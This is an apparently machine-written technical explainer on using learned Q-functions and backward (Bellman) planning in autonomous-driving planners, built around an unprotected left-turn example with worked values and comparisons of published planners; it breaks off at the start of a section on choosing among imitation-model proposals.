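# Backward planning with learned Q-functions for driving policies, and how it can be made safer

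## Driving as a sequence of decisions with values

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. One part of that software, the planner, decides what the car should do next, such as whether to keep its lane, overtake, stop for a pedestrian or pull out into traffic. Engineers have traditionally built planners from hand-written rules and hand-tuned formulas that score the possible actions. Many newer planners learn from data instead. Some imitate recorded human drivers, while others use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions using numerical rewards for their consequences.

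Some driving planners use a Q-function, which estimates how well things will turn out if the car takes a given action now. The planner compares the estimates for the available actions and takes the action with the highest one. Each estimate is a single number that can account for much later consequences, so the planner can choose an action with a small immediate disadvantage, such as waiting, if it leads to a better outcome later.

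### The left turn as a decision problem

An unprotected left turn, in a country that drives on the right, crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow to stop that traffic. *Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives the turning car the lowest priority at a junction without signals, so it must yield to everyone else without knowing what the other drivers intend. Waiting until the road is empty does not solve the problem. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) compared several planners in simulated left turns across dense traffic. One waited longer than it needed to, and another ended up in deadlock with the oncoming cars.

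To treat the turn as a learning problem, a designer first has to define the state, the description of the situation on which the car bases its decision. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) defines the state for a left turn using the car itself and the vehicles approaching from both directions. The state should be complete enough that knowing earlier history would not improve predictions of what comes next. This requirement is called the Markov property. A single camera image does not meet it because two identical images can correspond to different speeds, as Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*.

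Planners therefore take a short history as input. *Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) gives its planner, ICDP, 16 frames from the preceding 1.5 seconds. In *DriveZero* (He, Hu, Su and colleagues, 2026), the carmaker Xiaomi EV's planner, DriveRL, receives five frames at a rate of five per second for up to 96 road users. But no amount of history reliably shows whether the oncoming driver means to yield, so the car has to act with some relevant information missing.

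An action is one of the things the car can do in a state. Designers differ widely in how finely they divide the car's options. *Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (2020) combines nine levels of acceleration with a yes-or-no instruction to turn, for 18 actions in total. In ICDP, an action is a whole trajectory of 32 points covering the next 3.2 seconds. A policy is a rule that gives the car's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. For example, one policy is to turn at the first gap, and another is to wait for a clear gap before turning.

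### Rewards and returns

After each action, the car receives a reward, a number that rates the immediate result. The planner chooses actions to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward.

A simplified left turn, with invented numbers, illustrates how these ideas combine. A car at a junction faces a gap in the oncoming traffic that it cannot judge well. It can turn now, or wait one period and turn in the clear gap that follows. The reward is 10 for a turn without a collision, −500 for a turn with one, and −1 for the period of waiting. The episode ends after either kind of turn.

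| State | Action | What follows | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear gap | Turn | Turn completed | 0.99 | +10 |
| Unclear gap | Turn | Collision | 0.01 | −500 |
| Unclear gap | Wait | Clear gap | 1 | −1 |
| Clear gap | Turn | Turn completed | 0.999 | +10 |
| Clear gap | Turn | Collision | 0.001 | −500 |

Designers choose the rewards, and published choices vary widely. *Autonomous Driving at Intersections* sets the collision penalty at −4,000,000 and the reward for reaching the goal at +4,000,000. With only those two terms, a turn with a 49% chance of a crash would have a positive expected return, although a car that can also wait for a better gap may still decline it. DriveRL gives 0.5 for first reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. In ICDP, a collision at any point in the 3.2-second trajectory replaces the trajectory's entire reward with −5. A planner's choices depend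 on these weights, so even a perfect estimate of the return will produce poor driving if the reward penalizes crashes too lightly.

Most systems also discount, so that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. DriveRL and ICDP both use γ = 0.99 per step, but a step lasts 0.2 seconds in DriveRL and 0.1 seconds in ICDP. A reward ten seconds away therefore keeps about 61% of its weight in DriveRL and about 37% in ICDP. The left turn in the table uses no discounting (γ = 1), which does no harm in a task that ends after one or two decisions.

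### What a state and an action are worth

Traffic is partly random, so the same action in the same state can lead to different returns. Reinforcement learning works with the expected return, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Two functions express it:

- V(s) is the expected return when the car starts in state s and follows a stated policy from there on.
- Q(s, a) is the expected return when the car takes action a in state s and follows the stated policy afterwards.

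At the junction, Q(unclear gap, turn) averages over the values of a completed turn and a collision. Q(unclear gap, wait) is the penalty for waiting plus the value the car can expect at the clear gap. That expected value depends on what the car does next, so a Q-value is incomplete unless the policy is specified. If the car turns as soon as the clear gap arrives, it incurs the penalty for one period and gets its chance to finish. If it kept waiting at every gap, the penalties would accumulate indefinitely, and the same decision to wait would be worth far less.

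V is the value of a situation, and Q is the value of each option within it, so Q is more convenient for making a choice. If the table is correct, we can calculate both exactly. On a real road, nobody can look up the 0.01, so the planner needs an estimate from experience.

### How a neural network comes to estimate Q

The simplest way to store Q is a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, but the table soon becomes too large to manage. Bista gives the example of a robot with five actions and six state variables, each divided into 20 bins. Its table has 320 million entries, even without camera images. A table also provides no information about states that never came up in training, however similar they are to states that did.

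A neural network called a critic avoids both problems. It takes a state and an action and outputs an estimated value. All its estimates depend on the same parameters, so experience at one junction also changes the estimates for similar junctions. This sharing makes learning possible at this scale, but it also means the critic will output a number that looks reliable even for situations it has no experience of.

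Training uses recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. For each transition, the training program computes a target equal to the reward plus the discounted value that the critic currently assigns to the next state. It then adjusts the critic's parameters to move the estimate for the recorded action slightly towards the target, and repeats this over many transitions.

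If the critic's estimate for turning at the clear gap is 4 early in training, the record "unclear gap, wait, −1, clear gap" gives waiting a target of −1 + 4 = 3. If the estimate for waiting was 0, it goes up. The target for the record "clear gap, turn, completed" is just the reward of 10, because nothing follows it. Over many passes, the known outcomes at the end of the turn influence the estimates for earlier decisions. The Bellman equation, which relates the value of a decision to the value of the next one, justifies this procedure.

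Bootstrapping means training an estimate on targets that contain other estimates. It resembles ordinary curve fitting, except that the targets move whenever the critic changes. A common remedy is to compute the targets with a second, slowly changing copy of the critic. Selim and colleagues do this, moving the copy 0.5% of the way toward the critic at each update. Methods also differ in which next action they use to compute the target. Q-learning, the classic method, uses the action with the highest estimate, while ICDP draws four trajectories from its current policy and averages their values.

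### Learning by driving and learning from logs

In online learning, the program acts, observes the result, changes its policy and acts again, so it produces its own transitions. In offline learning, it trains on a fixed data set of past driving without acting.

A policy that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, so it can't learn on public roads. Reinforcement learning also needs far more driving experience than anyone can safely collect there, as *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) notes, so online learning takes place in simulators. DriveRL trained in 196,608 simulated worlds at once, on 96 graphics processors, for about 21 hours. At five steps a second, that amounts to up to 330 years of driving. Each world starts from a recorded traffic scene, but the car's actions then change what happens to it. A simulator can also stage events that are rare in logs.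 DriveRL's, for example, sometimes makes a vehicle ahead brake hard without warning.

The weak point is the simulated traffic. In DriveRL's main training setup, the other vehicles mostly replay their recorded paths or obey a simple car-following rule, and *DriveZero* acknowledges that neither kind responds to the policy's car as real drivers would. This is a serious limitation for left turns, because a formula determines whether the oncoming car slows down. To train the policy for its vehicles on real roads, the team switched to self-play, in which copies of the policy also drive some of the surrounding simulated cars.

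Offline learning uses real traffic, but the data show only what followed from the actions that drivers took. ICDP's data set holds 744,832 transitions from the driving logs of nuPlan, a public collection and benchmark. If hardly anyone in the logs turned into a certain kind of gap, the critic must extrapolate the value of doing so. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) regard some mismatch between the logged actions and the learned policy's as unavoidable, because the aim is a policy that drives better than the recorded one and therefore differently.

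Selim and colleagues raise the further problem that a log in which the human driver waited shows oncoming cars passing at full speed, but not whether they would have braked for a car that turned. Left turns may be common in the data and still rarely or never appear in combination with that traffic.

Driving logs are still useful for training. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) used an offline method that deliberately keeps its value estimates low to train a policy on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and this policy was more successful than the best imitation of the same drivers. Offline and online learning are harder to compare. On nuPlan's hard test scenarios with reacting traffic, DriveRL, which learned online in a simulator, scored 89.18 out of 100, and ICDP, which learned offline from logs, scored 72.87. But the two planners differ in many other ways, and the gap probably overstates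 DriveRL's advantage because the benchmark controls its reacting vehicles with the same kind of car-following rule that DriveRL trained with.

### Where the planner sits in the car

Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes the usual modular design as a chain in which sensors collect raw data, perception identifies objects and lanes, prediction estimates what other road users will do, planning picks a trajectory, and control carries it out through the steering, motor and brakes. The main alternative is an end-to-end system, in which one network maps sensor data to driving commands.

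A planner with a Q-function sits between perception and the controller. In Xiaomi's test vehicles, the object detection, mapping and navigation modules supply DriveRL with the surrounding road users, a local map and the points to aim for. Where the planner chooses among whole manoeuvres, such as yielding or changing lanes, a tracking controller turns the choice into motion. The Q-function has no direct access to sensor data, so if perception misjudges the speed of an oncoming car, the planner evaluates a turn using the wrong speed. To prepare for such errors, the Xiaomi team mixed imperfect output from real onboard perception into the training data.

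The planner typically makes a new decision several times a second. The table's single decision to wait would in practice be a series of decisions, each open to revision when the next frame arrives. A turn is harder to undo once the car is in the oncoming lane. At DriveRL's five steps a second, an hour of driving contains 18,000 decisions, and an error in the estimates could change any of them.

Designers of such systems do not fully trust comparisons between estimated action values. When DriveRL searches for an alternative to its policy's preferred action, it switches only if the alternative's estimated value is higher by a fixed margin, because a smaller difference "may be noise rather than a better action". Choosing the highest of several imperfect estimates also tends to favour one that is too high, which can lead the car to take a worse action.

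## Backward planning and what it is not

The left turn in the table is small enough to solve exactly, without a critic. The calculation starts with the last decision the car can make and works back to the first. In the clear gap the car can only turn, and weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

Q(clear gap, turn) = 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 500 = 9.49

Waiting at the unclear gap costs 1 and leads to the clear gap, so its value follows directly:

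Q(unclear gap, wait) = −1 + 9.49 = 8.49

Turning immediately ends the episode, so no later value comes into it:

Q(unclear gap, turn) = 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9

The car should wait. We can tell this without tracing everything that could happen after waiting, because the 9.49 already sums up what happens from the clear gap onward.

The general rule is the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

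Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over everything the traffic might do. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, so it matters when the next state offers a choice. If the car could also let the clear gap pass and wait for another just like it, that option would be worth −1 + 9.49 = 8.49, and the maximum would still be 9.49. Replacing the maximum with an average over a given policy's actions gives the value of following that policy, which ICDP's critic estimates.

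As it applies to Q-functions, backward planning means working backward from the value of later situations to the value of the decisions that lead to them. The policy then uses those values to choose actions in the usual forward order.

Planning backward takes far less computation than checking every sequence of actions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) considers a car with ten possible accelerations along the lane and ten across it, which makes 100 actions. There are 100^T sequences of T actions, so at ten decisions a second, one second of driving has 10^20 sequences. The backward calculation takes work proportional to T times the number of actions times the number of states, because it computes the value of each state once and reuses it for every path through that state.

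The difficulty is the number of states. The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, describe each nearby vehicle by six quantities. With only ten values for each quantity, one vehicle has a million possible states and five vehicles have 10^30, too many to store in a table.

### From the table to a network

A critic takes the place of the table, and recorded transitions take the place of the known probabilities. The usual way of training a critic, by moving its estimates towards targets, is called temporal-difference learning. The gap between target and estimate is the temporal-difference error:

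δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The first two terms form the target, and the last is the current estimate. The training program moves the estimate toward the target by a fraction α of the error. In a network, it adjusts each parameter in proportion to that parameter's influence on the estimate.

Suppose all the estimates for the left turn start at 0 and α is 0.5. The program first processes a record of waiting. The target is −1 + 0, so the estimate for waiting falls to −0.5. The program then processes a record of a completed turn in the clear gap. The target is 10, so the estimate for turning in that gap rises to 5. The estimate for waiting stays at −0.5 until the program processes the record of waiting again. The target is then −1 + 5 = 4, which raises the estimate to 1.75.

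This is the slowest form of bootstrapping. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a one-step update carries information about rewards back by only one step. At ten decisions a second, a collision five seconds after the decision that caused it is 50 steps away. The estimates are also averages over many records. In any one record, a turn in the clear gap returns either 10 or −500, so the estimate settles near 9.49 only after many small adjustments over very many records.

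Errors also travel backward in the same way. If the critic undervalues the turn in the clear gap by 4 points, waiting appears to be worth 4.49. The car then wrongly turns immediately, even though it correctly values that action at 4.9. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) describes how such errors compound from step to step. According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), the problem is worse in offline learning because the program cannot collect new experience to correct a wrong target.

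Selim and colleagues compute targets using a slowly changing copy of the critic, called a target network. This does not prevent such errors, because a steady target can still be wrong.

### Other meanings of "backward"

*Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt, 2020) uses "backward planning" for a method in which a model predicts which earlier states could have led to a given state. After each real step, the learning program updates the value of the state s it has just left. It then uses the model to predict a likely predecessor s̃ and moves the value of s̃ towards r + γV(s).

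Backward planning uses ordinary temporal-difference updates, with a model to find the earlier estimates that new information affects. It also limits some of the damage from a bad model. A poor forward model can pull the value of a real state towards an imagined outcome that could never happen, whereas a poor backward model mostly corrupts the values of imagined states. In a network with shared parameters, though, those errors can spread to real states.

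In experiments by Chelu and colleagues, backward models worked better than forward models where many states lead into a few, and worse where a few states lead to many. A backward model also depends on the policy. For example, if a car is stranded in the middle of a junction, how it usually drives determines whether it probably got there by hesitating or by following a queue. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't need a backward model, because each recorded transition already contains both the earlier and the later state.

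*Backward Learning for Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2023) starts a similar model at a goal and simulates backward with random actions. The method links the resulting transitions into a graph and uses the graph to build better examples for a policy to imitate.

Safety engineers also work backward from collisions to find the states from which a car can no longer avoid one. This calculation identifies unsafe states but does not estimate a return.

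In end-to-end driving, backward planning can refer to the order in which information flows inside a network. *CoIRL-AD* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to the planning head, the part of the network that outputs the trajectory. Its planner represents a trajectory as a series of displacements from one waypoint to the next, and computes a set of features for each waypoint. A mask controls which features can influence which displacement. An ordinary causal mask lets each displacement depend on the features of its own waypoint and earlier ones, while the inverse mask in CoIRL-AD replaces the earlier waypoints with later ones.

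The mask lets the first displacement draw on the features of the whole trajectory, while the last can draw only on its own. The reasoning is that human drivers decide where to go before they decide how to steer, and that a car carries out only the first part of a plan before it plans again. The network produces the displacements together, so it does not fix the later waypoints first, and the mask does not calculate any values.

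Zheng and colleagues tested the mask on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving. CoIRL-AD trains two versions of the planning module side by side, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. At intervals, the training program compares their rewards, and the one with the higher reward wins. If the gap is moderate, the program blends the winner's parameters into the loser's. If the gap is large, it replaces the loser's parameters with the winner's. LAW, the baseline, learns only by imitation. The table gives averages over planning horizons of one, two and three seconds.

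| Planner | Mask | Distance from the human trajectory (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAW | None | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| LAW | Inverse | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| CoIRL-AD | None | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| CoIRL-AD | Causal | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| CoIRL-AD | Causal for imitation, inverse for reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| CoIRL-AD | Inverse | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| CoIRL-AD without competition | Inverse | 0.72 | 0.29 |

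The inverse mask made the imitation planner worse and helped only when combined with reinforcement learning and the competition. Compared with using no mask, it brought the full system one centimetre closer to the human trajectory and cut the collision rate from 0.24% to 0.18%. The comparison gives no spread across training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of this improvement is chance. The recorded traffic also could not react to the planned trajectories. The result modestly supports one design choice in one system and does not show whether Q-functions work.

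### Forward planning and combinations of the two

When a decision is needed, a forward planner predicts what would follow from each candidate action and compares the outcomes. At the junction, it would simulate turning now, with various responses from the oncoming driver, and then simulate waiting. It can account for the exact scene in front of the car, and engineers can inspect its predictions. But it has to run these simulations while the car is moving, and it doesn't account for anything that would happen after they end.

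Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate the limit of planning only a short way ahead with a motorway exit 200 metres away. Such a planner cannot determine whether moving towards the exit lane now will get the car to the exit. A Q-function can account for the exit at any distance, provided that training has carried the value of reaching it back to the car's current position. It is impossible to tell from the Q-value alone whether training has done this.

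Many planners therefore simulate a few steps and use a learned value for the rest. With a simulation of H steps, the estimate for a candidate is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)r_H + γ^H V(s_H)

The rewards come from forward planning and the final term from backward planning. CoIRL-AD does something similar during training. For each sampled trajectory, a learned world model predicts the scene 1.5 seconds ahead, and the critic adds a value for that scene. So CoIRL-AD uses backward planning in the Bellman sense in its critic, not its mask. When Zheng and colleagues removed the competition, the critic's values for predicted scenes climbed rapidly. They concluded that the policy was exploiting errors in the world model.

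LeTS-Drive, from *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), combines planning and learning to drive in dense, disorderly traffic with cars, motorcycles and buses. It searches forward through a tree of possible futures, using learned heuristics so that it doesn't have to search as deep. It then uses the search results to improve the heuristics. In simulation, LeTS-Drive clearly outperformed either planning or learning alone.

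### The case against Q-functions in driving

Mobileye researchers have made some of the most detailed objections to learning Q-functions for driving. In *Long-term Planning by Short-term Prediction*, Shalev-Shwartz, Ben-Zrihem and colleagues (2016) first objected that traffic may violate the Markov property, on which the Bellman equation depends. The next state also depends on other drivers, whose behaviour may depend on things that the state leaves out. Their example is a car keeping its distance from the one ahead, with the gap and the relative speed as its state. These are enough to predict the car's own motion but not whether the driver ahead is about to brake.

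Their other objection was that driving has continuous states and actions, so a planner must approximate Q. They considered Q hard to approximate because it is complicated and sensitive to noise, and because learning it requires implicitly understanding how the whole traffic scene evolves. In their experience, Q-based methods "rarely work out-of-the-box" in driving and need long training and carefully designed rewards, but neither of their two driving examples includes a Q-function for comparison.

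The alternative method trained the policy directly. One network predicted the next reward and another the next state, and the training program traced the effect of each action through the predicted sequence. Anything the prediction missed, such as another driver's sudden acceleration, entered the sequence as an unexplained disturbance. In a simulated roundabout where, on average, half the drivers were aggressive and half were defensive, the policy learned to give way to the aggressive drivers and merge in front of the defensive ones.

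A year later, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described a problem they considered more severe than the Markov assumption. It concerns how often the car makes decisions, and their argument runs as follows:

1. The car chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds.
2. One such choice hardly changes the eventual outcome. With an empty road and an exit 200 metres ahead, starting the lane change now is worth almost the same as starting it 0.1 seconds later.
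3. The estimated Q-values contain noise, both from the approximation and from errors in measuring the state.
4. The noise can easily exceed the difference between the actions, so learning which one is better becomes extremely slow.

They added that a better network would not remove the problem, because it follows from the definition of Q.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved a general version. Let the car hold an action for a short time δt. The reward it collects in that time is proportional to δt, and so is the change in its state. If neighbouring states have similar values, the value of the state it reaches differs from V(s) only by an amount of the same order. Therefore

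Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt)

where O(δt) stands for a term that shrinks at least in proportion to δt. Halving the time step roughly halves the differences between the actions, but nothing makes the critic's error shrink with them. In the limit, Q is the same for every action and cannot rank them at all. Two standard Q-function methods collapsed at small time steps in their experiments.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a wrong choice does. Picking the worse of two actions with almost equal values does little harm once, but the harm adds up with repetition. For example, a car that keeps putting off its lane change by a tenth of a second loses almost nothing each time but eventually misses the exit.

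The proof also assumes that values change smoothly from state to state. But the value may drop steeply at the last point where a turning car can still stop short of the oncoming lane, and a tenth of a second can matter a great deal there. So the noise argument is more convincing for routine adjustments than for decisions that can't be reversed.

As a remedy, Tallec and colleagues proposed learning V(s) separately from the rescaled advantage, (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / δt. Dividing by the time step keeps the differences between actions large enough to learn, and their method performed much more consistently across time-step sizes. DriveRL deals with the same noise more crudely, at decision time, by switching actions only when the estimated improvement exceeds a fixed margin.

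### Adding history to the state

The usual reply to the Markov objection is to add more information to the state. In their 2016 roundabout example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves included the other cars' accelerations, which they called vital for telling aggressive drivers from defensive ones. ICDP and DriveRL use a short history of the scene for similar reasons.

In *CarPlanner*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that history helps a learned value. Their planner's state includes the past positions of the car and of other road users. When they randomly hid the car's own past positions and current speed during training, the planner's score on a set of nuPlan scenarios fell from 94.07 to 89.51. They attributed the drop to poorer estimates of how much better one action was than another. The test hid only information about the car itself, so it does not show how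 much history reduces uncertainty about other drivers.

If the state doesn't include whether another driver intends to yield, a critic can still learn a Q-value averaged over drivers who yield and drivers who don't. That average is accurate only for the mix of drivers in the training data. In a city where fewer drivers yield, the same Q-value for turning would be too high.

The 2016 paper mentions more ambitious responses, such as modeling the driver's intention as a hidden part of the state or treating traffic as a game between several decision-makers. Its successor instead uses frequent replanning, so that the car can respond when other drivers do something the model did not predict. But more frequent decisions also make the differences between short actions smaller. A planner can avoid this conflict by evaluating long actions while still reconsidering them often.

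### Whole trajectories as actions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this solution in 2017. They kept the Q-function but applied it to "semantic actions", which resemble a driving instructor's directions, such as following the car ahead or overtaking it on the left. Each action combines a lateral position, a longitudinal goal, a level of aggressiveness and a way of timing the lateral and longitudinal movements. There are about 10,000 combinations, however far ahead the planner looks. The planner turns each one into a trajectory of perhaps ten seconds, but chooses again every 0.1 seconds.

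The differences between such actions are large. Suppose the car is behind a slow truck shortly before its exit. Staying there and overtaking lead to very different outcomes, so a moderate error in the estimates need not change which option ranks higher. The average reward along the overtaking trajectory doesn't account for whether the car can get back in time for the exit, and the authors proposed using a learned Q-function to estimate this. Their objection therefore applies to Q-functions over very short actions and does not rule out a planner like ICDP, which evaluates 3.2-second trajectories.

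Outside driving, *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) supports the idea. It trains a critic that takes a whole sequence of h actions as input. The training target is the sum of the h rewards that followed plus the value of the next sequence, so one update carries information back h steps. The older n-step return also adds up several rewards but credits them all to the first action, which biases the estimate if the policy would not have chosen the later actions. Giving the critic the whole sequence removes that bias.

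Zhang and colleagues note that longer trajectories make a planner less reactive and leave it with less data. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* adds a condition for learning near-optimal sequences, open-loop consistency, which roughly means that carrying out a recorded sequence without reacting to what happens along the way would lead to the same results as in the data. Driving logs can easily violate this condition. For example, a human driver may have accelerated through a gap because the oncoming car had begun to slow down. A planner that copies the acceleration without that cue faces a greater risk than the recorded outcomes suggest.

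Replanning reduces the danger, but the critic estimates the value of completing a trajectory that the car may abandon after a tenth of a second. Its estimate is therefore for a less flexible policy than the one the car follows, and it can undervalue a cautious start that leaves the car free to stop.

### Training the policy directly

Some recent planners don't choose actions by Q-value. They use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if its results were better than expected and less likely if they were worse. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used example, also limits how much the policy changes in each round of training. PPO usually trains a critic to estimate the expected results.

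*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses PPO with a simple reward based on how much of its route the car completes. Collisions end the episode, and lesser faults such as speeding reduce the reward. On a nuPlan benchmark, with perfect information about the surrounding traffic, CaRL scored 91.3 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and 90.6 when they reacted. It beat the other purely learned planners in the comparison, but the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored higher, with 92.8 and 92.1.

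Jaeger and colleagues chose PPO for CaRL partly because it can learn from sums of rewards the car actually received, and so depends less on passing estimates back one step at a time. They suggested that Q-learning "may have a harder time" with a reward that gives so little guidance along the way, but they did not test this. CaRL's results therefore show that policy gradients can work well in driving, but not that Q-learning would have failed.

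CarPlanner also uses PPO. On a different set of nuPlan scenarios, it scored 94.07 to PDM-Closed's 90.05 in replayed traffic, and 91.1 to PDM-Closed's 91.64 in reacting traffic. Its discount factor is only 0.1, so a reward's weight falls tenfold with each step, and rewards beyond the next step barely affect its value estimates. Much of its longer-range guidance comes from a reward for staying close to the human driver's recorded path and from a final selection among up to 60 trajectories.

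That selection combines a learned score with rules for safety, progress and comfort. CaRL instead takes its action directly from the policy. In both planners, an overestimated value can distort training, but it cannot directly make the planner choose an action while driving, as it can in a planner that picks the action with the highest Q-value.

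## From a Q-function to candidate driving policies

A Q-function only rates actions, so the planner needs a way to generate them. If there are 18 possible actions, it can evaluate them all and take the best. But a trajectory of 32 points, like those in ICDP, has 64 coordinates. Even with only ten possible values for each coordinate, there are 10^64 trajectories, and a car could drive almost none of them. The planner has to find good trajectories while evaluating only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

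There are five main ways to turn a Q-function into a driving policy. The planner can pick the candidate with the highest Q-value from a prepared set. It can use a second network, trained to output actions with high Q-values. It can use the Q-function to choose among trajectories proposed by an imitation model. It can adjust a proposal in the direction that raises its Q-value. Or it can simulate a few seconds of driving and use a learned value for what comes later. These methods differ in how much computation they need and in how far the car can depart from recorded driving. The Q-function's estimates are based on less data the further the car departs.

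### Taking the maximum over a set of curves

A useful set contains trajectories that a car can drive and that suit the road. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) points out that random combinations of curvature and acceleration are a poor starting point because most of the resulting trajectories do not follow the lanes. Planners usually build the set in the Frenet frame, a coordinate system in which s is the distance along a reference line, such as the lane centre, and d is the sideways distance from that line. If the reference line is the lane centre, a car that follows it has d = 0 even when the road bends.

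For the sideways movement, many planners use a quintic, a polynomial of degree five:

d(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + a₃t³ + a₄t⁴ + a₅t⁵

It has six coefficients, so six conditions determine it. These are the car's offset, sideways speed and sideways acceleration at the start, and the same three quantities at the end. A formula then gives the coefficients directly, without any search. If the car starts and finishes parallel to the lane, with no sideways acceleration, a shift of D metres in T seconds is

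d(t) = d₀ + D(10u³ − 15u⁴ + 6u⁵), where u = t/T

For a lane change of 3.5 metres in 5 seconds, the car has moved 0.36 metres sideways after a quarter of the time and 1.75 metres after half. The sideways acceleration peaks at about 0.8 m/s². Halving the duration quadruples that peak to 3.2 m/s², so the planner can discard curves that are too abrupt before the critic scores them.

Varying the end conditions produces the set of candidates. *A Dynamic Motion Planning Framework for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (2019) spaces the end points 0.1 metres apart across the road and 0.2 metres apart along it. At that spacing, a window 2 metres wide and 20 metres long holds 2,121 end points. *Path Diffuser* (2025) combines a similar quintic with a constant speed along the road, and takes the speeds and offsets from a grid. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* samples more varied speed profiles, including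 stopping and accelerating, and then adds sideways movements such as a lane change or a slight swerve around an obstacle.

At the left turn, the reference line bends through the junction. The useful candidates all stay close to it and differ mainly in speed. One waits at the stop line, another creeps forward and a third accelerates through the gap.

A planner can also narrow the set in two stages. In *An Autonomous Driving Framework for Long-term Decision-making and Short-term Trajectory Planning* (2020), a higher-level module chooses a manoeuvre and a desired speed, then a local planner generates curves and picks one using a hand-designed cost function. With this split, a Q-function would have to rate only a few manoeuvres.

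TRAVL applies a Q-function to the curves themselves. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, describe how it samples roughly 10,000 trajectories in each state and takes the one with the highest value of

Q(s, τ) = R(s, τ) + V(s, τ)

where τ is the trajectory, R is the predicted reward over its length and V is the predicted value of what comes after it. A large network processes the map and the recent traffic once. For each trajectory, the program then looks up the resulting features at the points where the car would be, and two small networks turn them into R and V. This keeps the cost of 10,000 evaluations manageable, because TRAVL doesn't simulate the traffic separately for each one.

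TRAVL learns from its own driving in a simulator, using ordinary Q-learning targets, and from trajectories it did not drive. For these, it keeps the other vehicles' movements unchanged, puts the car on a different trajectory and calculates the reward the car would have received. The other drivers cannot react to the change, so TRAVL uses these imagined results to train only R, where the error has less time to accumulate. The sum is a Q-function in the strict sense because TRAVL trains it on Bellman targets.

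The developers tested the planner on 256 simulated motorway scenarios, each designed around a difficulty such as a vehicle cutting in. They gave every planner the exact positions of the surrounding traffic. The baselines were a simplified form of Rainbow, which is a Q-learning method, and A3C, which is a policy-gradient method. Each baseline had two versions, one that chose among 63 combinations of steering and throttle and one that chose among whole trajectories.

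| Planner | Collisions with steering and throttle (%) | Collisions with trajectories (%) | Scenarios passed with trajectories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 17.7 | 26.1 | 61.7 |
| PPO | 16.3 | 24.9 | 27.3 |
| A3C | 15.9 | 13.7 | 36.2 |
| Rainbow, simplified | 27.0 | 4.8 | 81.4 |
| TRAVL | – | 2.6 | 86.5 |

Switching to trajectories helped the Q-learning method most, which fits the argument that Q-functions rank long actions more reliably than short ones. Some of the gain may come from the curves, which already follow the lanes. TRAVL's advantage over Rainbow is less certain because the difference is only about 7 collisions against about 12. In simulated traffic without staged difficulties, TRAVL still collided in 8.9% of scenarios.

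Choosing the curve with the highest Q-value from a set can lead to driving very unlike a human's, because any curve in the set can be chosen, even if no driver has ever chosen anything like it in that situation. The set guarantees a plausible shape, but it may lack the unusual swerve needed in an emergency.

### Training an actor

An actor is a network that takes the state and outputs an action. It removes the need to search through candidates while driving. The critic learns the value of the actor's behaviour, and the training program adjusts the actor to increase

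E[Q(s, π(s))]

where π(s) is the actor's output in state s. To do this, the program calculates how Q changes with the action and how the action changes with each of the actor's parameters, and multiplies the two. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method of this kind, makes the actor's output random and adds a bonus for keeping it varied, so that training continues to try alternatives.

The actor can output fewer values than the full 64 coordinates. The SAC planner in *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in the Presence of Uncertainty* (Rezaee, Yadmellat and Chamorro, 2021) outputs only a final speed and a final sideways offset. A fixed formula then computes a gradual change from the car's current speed and offset to those values. Similarly, *PlanRL* (2026) uses a quintic polynomial in a reinforcement-learning driver to connect the car's current sideways motion to a chosen end state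 one second later.

Of the five options, an actor needs the least computation to choose an action, because it takes only one pass through one network and the car doesn't need the critic. Most of the computation goes into training, where the actor and critic keep changing in response to each other.

An actor can also stray furthest from recorded driving, because the objective above doesn't refer to it. Training moves the actor towards any action the critic rates highly, including actions it overrates. A designer can add a penalty for departing from human behaviour, but then has to decide how heavily to weight that penalty against the critic's value estimates.

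### Choosing among an imitation model's proposals

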